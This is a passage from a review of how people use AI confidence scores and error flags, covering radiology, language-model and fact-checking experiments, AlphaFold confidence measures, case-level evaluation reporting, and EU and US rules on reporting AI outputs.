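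Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists treating evidence they share with the program as if it were independent. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A faint shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 30%, and the program, responding to the same shadow, also gives 30%. The program has added no new information, so the estimate should stay at 30%. The shadow has already multiplied the odds by 3.9, and a radiologist who treats the program's estimate as independent evidence would multiply them by 3.9 again and arrive at 62%. The radiologists in the study gave the program's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight, which in this example would still raise the estimate too far, to 38%. The same low weight meant that they gained too little when the program was confident and right.

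About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the program's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite two later analyses of who benefits. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who benefited, while Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested two remedies in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Hospitals could train people to combine probabilities, which is hard, or developers could build programs that focus on information the doctor is not already using.

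The experiment used a 2019 image classifier and past cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as the system introduced a program that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the program on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't. They rejected 30% of the flags at first, but only 12% by the second year.

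The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while reading speed stayed stable and patient mortality did not change. These results are reassuring about safety, but mortality is a coarse measure, and a radiologist's agreement with a flag does not show that the flag was right. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none, so the same flag could lead to a different diagnosis depending on which radiologist read the scan.

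### What readers think a language model knows

Most users of a language model see no probability and have to infer its confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose this way. In the two main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities.

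The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by trusting the models too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting wrong answers.

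Readers had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Wording also had a strong effect. Readers trusted answers with "I am not sure" least, those with "I am somewhat sure" more, and those with "I am sure" most. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the ordinary explanations. The researchers selected these responses from existing data and did not test a chatbot that adjusts its own wording, and all three models are old. Still, the result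 shows that readers can use a hedge when it reflects the model's confidence.

However, participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the census participants, they could recognize a doubtful answer without having a better one. In practice, they could have looked up the answer, which is probably the main use of a warning, but the experiment did not test this.

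Hedging that does not track errors only lowers trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedged answers made users less confident and less willing to accept them, but no more accurate.

### How a flag can fail

Flags can fail when there are too many of them. Suppose 50 patients on a ward are seriously ill. A strict cutoff raises alarms for 40 of them, and staff act promptly on 80% of alarms, so 32 patients get help in time. A more lenient cutoff raises alarms for 45 but also produces many more false alarms. If staff then act promptly on only 60% of alarms, 27 patients get help in time. Sepsis alarms clearly carry this risk, since only about one in eight was right in the Michigan test. But staff don't always become less responsive, and the radiologists who used the embolism program came to reject fewer flags over time.

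Users may also check unflagged cases less carefully. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. This is partly sensible, because confident outputs need less checking, but it makes the user dependent on the flag catching most of the errors. For example, an unaided reader might find 60 out of 100 errors. If a flag marks 80 of the errors, and the reader finds 90% of those but only 10% of the rest, the total rises to 74. If the flag marks only 60, the total is 58, slightly worse than with no flag.

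Users interpret confidence ratings in different ways, and some treat high confidence as proof. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence rating means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that 21 participants verified nothing even after seeing uncertainty information about a language model's answers, some because they trusted the AI.

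Biologists could make the same mistake with pLDDT, since about 10% of the residues scoring above 90 in Terwilliger and colleagues' sample were more than 2 Å out of place. This is only an analogy, because none of the experiments described here tested how biologists use pLDDT or PAE. A biologist looking at a loop with a score of 60 often knows no more than AlphaFold about where it belongs, and so is in the same position as the census participants. Outside knowledge can help, as when the AlphaFold team doubted its confident model of the transporter LmrP because it knew how such proteins move. Crystallographers can also let software weight a model by its scores instead of judging each score by eye.

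### Learning to read a bad score

People can learn from experience to correct for a misleading confidence score. Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026) showed 200 people an AI's confidence in its answers to a visual puzzle and asked them to predict whether each answer was right. The puzzle had no solution, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants learned whether the AI was right after each of 50 trials. It was right half the time, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy.

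| AI was usually right when its confidence was | Correct predictions, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Above 75% (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| Above 25% (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
| Below 50% (reversed) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI about as well as they learned to use calibrated scores. A reversed scale, where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder, and 44% of the group given it never learned it. These results suggest that ranking answers well by reliability matters more than exact calibration for someone who uses a system daily and soon learns whether it was right. Few users get such quick feedback. A biologist may wait months for a measured structure, and a chatbot user may never discover an error. The scores in the experiment also separated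 right answers from wrong ones unusually well, and using them perfectly would have given 97% accuracy.

### Numbers, bands, words and silence

The fact-checking experiment gives the best evidence on how much detail to show. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, using probabilities from GPT-4o that the researchers had calibrated. In the second stage, about 2,000 people each judged 40 statements under several conditions. They were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the exact probability and 72.5% of the time when they saw one of only three values (24%, 57% or 81%), a difference easily explained by chance. This result supports coarse bands like those in the AlphaFold Database. It doesn't show whether colour helps, because participants saw only numbers in the three-value version, even though the researchers call it "stoplight". Three levels may also be too few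 for users who need different cutoffs.

For the other formats, the evidence is thinner:

- **Frequencies.** *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which stating uncertainty as a frequency ("8 times out of 10", for example) helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. Zhang and colleagues also used frequencies, and got better reliance but no better decisions.
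- **Ranges.** According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Bhatt and colleagues (2021) report that people decide better with an estimate and a range than with the estimate alone. In its own question-answering experiment, the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched answers.
- **Reasons for the uncertainty.** In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.
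- **No answer.** *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that cutting a language model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers came with a confidence estimate (a label, a percentage or a bubble), information about sources, or no indicator. Confidence and source indicators had only a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display. Because the experiment measured impressions rather than decisions, we can't tell from it which format prevents the most errors. It suggests that the choice between a label and a percentage affects people's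 impressions less than whether the chatbot turns out to be right.

### Showing confidence or routing cases

A designer can use the confidence score to decide who handles each case, instead of showing the score to a person. The fact-checking experiment compared the two approaches.

| Arrangement | Correct | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
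| People decide, seeing the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest seeing the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Showing people the AI's probability clearly improved their performance, by about 3.5 percentage points, but they still did slightly worse than if they had always followed the AI. Routing, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, did better than either approach and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases left to them added almost nothing.

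In the best arrangement, the AI decided any statement it rated below 33% or above 69% likely to be true. People who saw the same probability and could search the web were no more accurate on those statements, even though nearly a third of the AI's decisions at 69% would be wrong. They trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

The radiologists' results support the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the program for one finding, airspace opacity, if missing it is very harmful. Radiologists would take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the program's probability. Nobody has tried this division on patients, whereas Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used a first group of participants to predict their results and tested those predictions on a second group.

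One argument against routing is that the AI's calibration may not hold when the cases change. The fact-checking AI had well-calibrated probabilities because the researchers had tens of thousands of labelled statements from the same collection. If the AI becomes overconfident on new cases, it will decide some of them wrongly without human review, whereas a person who sees every case might notice. People may also have information that the AI lacks, as the radiologists did with clinical history, and training might teach them to combine it with the AI's estimate better than these participants did. A hospital or court may also want a person to make every decision, in which case showing the probability is much better than withholding it.

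Better AI weakens some of these arguments and strengthens others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, sending some statements to people would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all. Human checkers would also get little practice at catching errors, because there would be so few. Routing can still keep a person on every case, as in the MASAI trial, where a radiologist read every scan.

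## What should be reported with each output, and what do rules require?

Someone has to know what a confidence score refers to and when it fails, whether a designer shows the score to people or uses it to route cases. Developers can report this information for the whole system or with each output.

A system report gives the overall accuracy of many past outputs, the spread of results and the accuracy for different groups of cases. For AlphaFold 2, it would include the median GDT_TS and the number of poor predictions at CASP14, and the steep drop in accuracy below about 30 related sequences. An output report describes one prediction, with its confidence estimate, the known limits that apply to it and any error flag. For the viral protein ORF8, it would include the low pLDDT and the number of related sequences AlphaFold 2 had found, which was only 19.

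Users need to know both the number for their own protein, such as 19, and what usually happens below 30, because either piece of information is of little use without the other.

### Publishing results case by case

Many AI evaluations give only an average for each test. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should break the averages down by the features that affect performance and publish the result for every test case.

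One example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its measured accuracy without improving the program. In another example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer, but it missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital deciding whether to keep a human reader would want to know about those cases, which can't be seen in the average.

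Researchers can look for such patterns themselves if they have the results for each case, but they rarely have them. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. They recommend releasing the system's score on each case, the correct answer, and any notes on the case's features.

Their examples of what to release omit the system's stated confidence, which is what someone setting an error flag needs most. With a table listing each output's confidence and whether it was correct, anyone could draw a reliability diagram or fit a recalibration. For MAI-DxO, such a table would show whether its probabilities could have warned doctors about its wrong diagnoses.

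Publishing so much detail requires labelling the features of every case, which takes a lot of work, and small groups produce false patterns. Suppose a system is 90% accurate on every kind of case, and researchers divide 1,024 test cases into 64 groups of 16. About four groups will show an accuracy of 75% or less by chance alone. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

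Privacy is a stronger objection in medicine. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results must stay private, but point out that medicine and psychology have made progress on sharing data despite this problem. A hospital could release only the score, the outcome and the patient's age band. For a rare disease, even these details might identify someone, so it would be safer to give access only to approved researchers.

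Burnell and colleagues don't discuss the risk that public test questions can get into the training data of later models, whose scores then rise without any real improvement. Developers can avoid this by publishing the scores and keeping the questions secret, but then outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key. Researchers needed the experimental data, for example, to show that the measured structure of T1029 was faulty. CASP largely avoids both problems because it uses new structures in every round and publishes all the predictions and numerical results afterwards. Few other fields have such a steady supply of new cases with reliable answers.

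### What has changed since 2023

Researchers now have places to publish case-by-case results. Burnell and colleagues had already praised HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford, for publishing them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items, or about 65 per item. The Every Eval Ever project gives developers a common format for both average and individual results.

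Published test results for AI models often omit settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same result, the developers had filled in none of these settings and the outside groups 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

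Some of the gaps arise because the developers had no reason to follow Reuel and colleagues' format when they published, but the missing settings are basic ones, such as the wording of the prompt. Outsiders who can't reproduce the average are even less likely to find out which cases a model gets wrong.

### What structural biologists attach to a model

Structural biology has gone further than most fields in reporting on single outputs. In the instructions for its 2026 round, CASP calls a structural model without reliable and detailed accuracy estimates "of very limited value". Groups submit their estimates with the coordinates. They must also describe their methods in an abstract, and CASP's assessors don't recognise groups that don't send one.

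Users particularly need accuracy estimates for nucleic acids and for proteins bound to small molecules, CASP17's new self-assessment categories. In CASP's view, deep learning methods for nucleic acids were usually no better than older ones in 2024, and both kinds of method failed badly when no similar structure was known. Predictions of bound small molecules also often fell short of experimental accuracy.

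When someone shares a predicted structure, the file format affects whether the recipient gets the confidence estimates and reads them correctly. AlphaFold writes pLDDT into the column of the coordinate file that crystallographers use for the B-factor, which measures how blurred an atom's position is. A high B-factor usually means the position is uncertain, whereas a high pLDDT means the prediction is confident. A program that reads the column as B-factors will therefore treat the most confident parts of a prediction as the least certain. ModelCIF, a newer format for computed structures, avoids this mistake by storing each score with its name and type. The AlphaFold Database supplies PAE in a separate file, so a user who downloads only the coordinates gets no PAE warning that two well-predicted domains may be wrongly positioned relative to each other.

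The Protein Data Bank stopped accepting purely computed models in 2006. Researchers can deposit them in ModelArchive, which stores quality estimates with the coordinates and gives each model an identifier that a paper can cite. For measured structures, many journals require the Protein Data Bank's validation report, which lists doubtful residues and shows how well the model fits the data. Journal requirements for predicted structures vary more.

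Authors should also record which version of a model they used. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold version 6 release notes*, version 6 of the AlphaFold Database contains about 241 million structures. About 175 million of them (73%) have the same coordinates as in version 4, so a "version 6" label doesn't mean the prediction is new. The release also removed 39 million entries, and the amino-acid sequence changed in about 277,000 others. The website shows only the current version, so a reader who follows a link in an older paper may find a different model or none. Older versions can still be downloaded as sets covering whole organisms.

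### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or prioritise emergency patients, and AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no figure. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the system's purpose and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect its accuracy. When appropriate, they must give its performance for "specific persons or groups of persons".

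A provider can meet all these requirements with a report on the system as a whole. For example, the instructions for a program that reads scans might give its accuracy as 92% and warn that it is lower on images from older scanners. The eight wrong results in every hundred could still look exactly like the correct ones.

Other parts of the Act come closer to the single output:

- **Interpretation.** Article 13 also requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".
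- **Oversight.** Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to disregard its output "in any particular situation". The article doesn't specify what information that person should have about the output's reliability.
- **Explanation.** Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers most of the listed high-risk uses, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.
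- **Marking.** Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, as AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* explains. The mark identifies where the content came from, and a correct answer and a wrong one get the same mark.

None of these articles expressly requires a confidence estimate with each output. Arguably, a provider whose system calculates such an estimate but hides it has not enabled anyone to "interpret" the output. That reading of Article 13 seems reasonable, but it is untested because the high-risk duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

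The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It therefore does not apply to a protein prediction program used only for research, although AlphaFold already reports more about each output than the Act would require.

### American rules on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices. Its general guidance on them, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has been a draft since January 2025. The draft contains "nonbinding recommendations", so manufacturers could choose another approach even after the FDA finalises it. It includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. The card describes the system as a whole, so a doctor would see the same card for every patient.

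Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include finalising this advice and drafting advice on generative AI. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper inviting comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

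The FDA's final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how a manufacturer can make certain changes to a device without a new application if the FDA authorised them when it authorised the device. This lets developers improve a model quickly, but an update may also change how often patients with a given score have the disease, and a doctor who has learned what a score of 60 means needs to know when that happens.

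American law comes closest to regulating individual outputs in an exemption from the definition of a medical device. Some software that advises health professionals is exempt if, among other conditions, it lets them "independently review the basis for such recommendations". This gives developers a reason to show the basis for each recommendation, but that basis is not an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. The condition also doesn't apply to software that the FDA regulates as a device.

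### American rules on hospital software

A separate set of federal rules covers electronic health record software, where many hospital predictions appear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals must use certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including the tool's developer, funder, intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the information had to be in plain language but could be behind a link. The same rule required developers to manage their tools' risks.

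Both requirements are about to end. ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. In the final rule, ONC added that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

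A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the information was mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. This is a good objection, because a system report is very useful to a committee choosing between two sepsis alarms, even though ONC's evidence shows that busy clinicians have little use for it. ONC could have stopped requiring the information in clinical software and still required developers to give it to hospitals.

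Many tools in patient records fall outside the FDA's review. The federal discrimination rule still requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It doesn't require anyone to check whether the predicted outcome occurs in about 15% of patients given a 15% risk. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to do their own monitoring of the tools.

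The commentary also recommends recording every result that staff reverse, and cites a Medicare trial that used AI to help decide whether to pay for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. People reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, bringing the total to 84%. Some of these may have been doubtful cases that the AI was right to leave to reviewers. But without the record, nobody outside the programme would have known how often human review changed the result.

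Clinicians seem to want guidance on how to act on an AI output, which neither the old rule nor the new one provides. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong outputs. The sample is small, but the answers fit ONC's finding that few clinicians open a model card.

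### Two example records

The two invented records below show what a useful output report could contain. One covers a predicted contact between two proteins, and the other covers a sepsis alarm for a hospital patient. The last column gives a failure that each field could help prevent.

| Field | Protein prediction | Clinical prediction | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The predicted contact has a DockQ of at least 0.49 | The patient meets the hospital's definition of sepsis within 12 hours | Two users take the same number as the answer to different questions |
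| Calibrated probability | 70% (ipTM 0.81) | 15% (raw score 62) | A biologist reads an ipTM of 0.81 as an 81% chance |
| Calibrated on | 300 pairs of different proteins, no antibodies | 20,000 adult stays at this hospital, 5% with sepsis | A function fitted on other cases gives wrong probabilities, as with pairs from the AlphaFold Database |
| Date and version | Predicted 3 November 2026, model 2.3; calibrated October 2026 | Scored 2 December 2026, 14:10, model 2.1; calibrated July 2026 | A relabelled old prediction passes for a new one, or an update changes what a score means |
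| Known blind spots | Shows one shape only; leaves out DNA and drugs; unreliable for effects of mutations | No maternity patients in the calibration data; this patient's blood results are missing | A user trusts a confident prediction of the wrong shape, as could have happened with LmrP |
| Recommended action | Test the contact by experiment before designing a drug | Examine within 30 minutes; don't start antibiotics on the score alone | A reader mistakes a label such as "likely pathogenic" for a diagnosis |
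| Who checks | The project's structural biologist, by 15 January | The ward nurse now, then the duty doctor if there are signs of infection | Everyone assumes that somebody else, or the system itself, has checked |

The recommended actions follow from the cost rule. The protein prediction has a 30% chance of missing the standard. If the experiment takes two weeks and an undetected error would waste 20 weeks, any chance above 10% justifies the experiment. Someone who only wants to illustrate a lecture could use the same prediction without a check. For the patient, a 15% risk of sepsis justifies an examination if missing a case would be more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary examination.

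Few people would read seven fields for every alarm. The nurse needs the event, the probability and the action on the screen, and the rest can be behind a link for the doctor or the safety team. Most of the other fields stay the same until the developer updates the model or the hospital recalibrates it, so software can copy them from the system report. The software should add only the blind spots that apply to the case, such as the missing blood results, because people would soon stop reading a warning that appears on every record.

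Whoever checks a prediction should add the result to the record, so that it can be used as a labelled case in the next recalibration. But if staff check only flagged outputs, they will learn nothing about errors that got no flag, and the new calibration will rest on an unrepresentative sample. A laboratory or hospital should therefore also check a random sample of the outputs it would normally accept.
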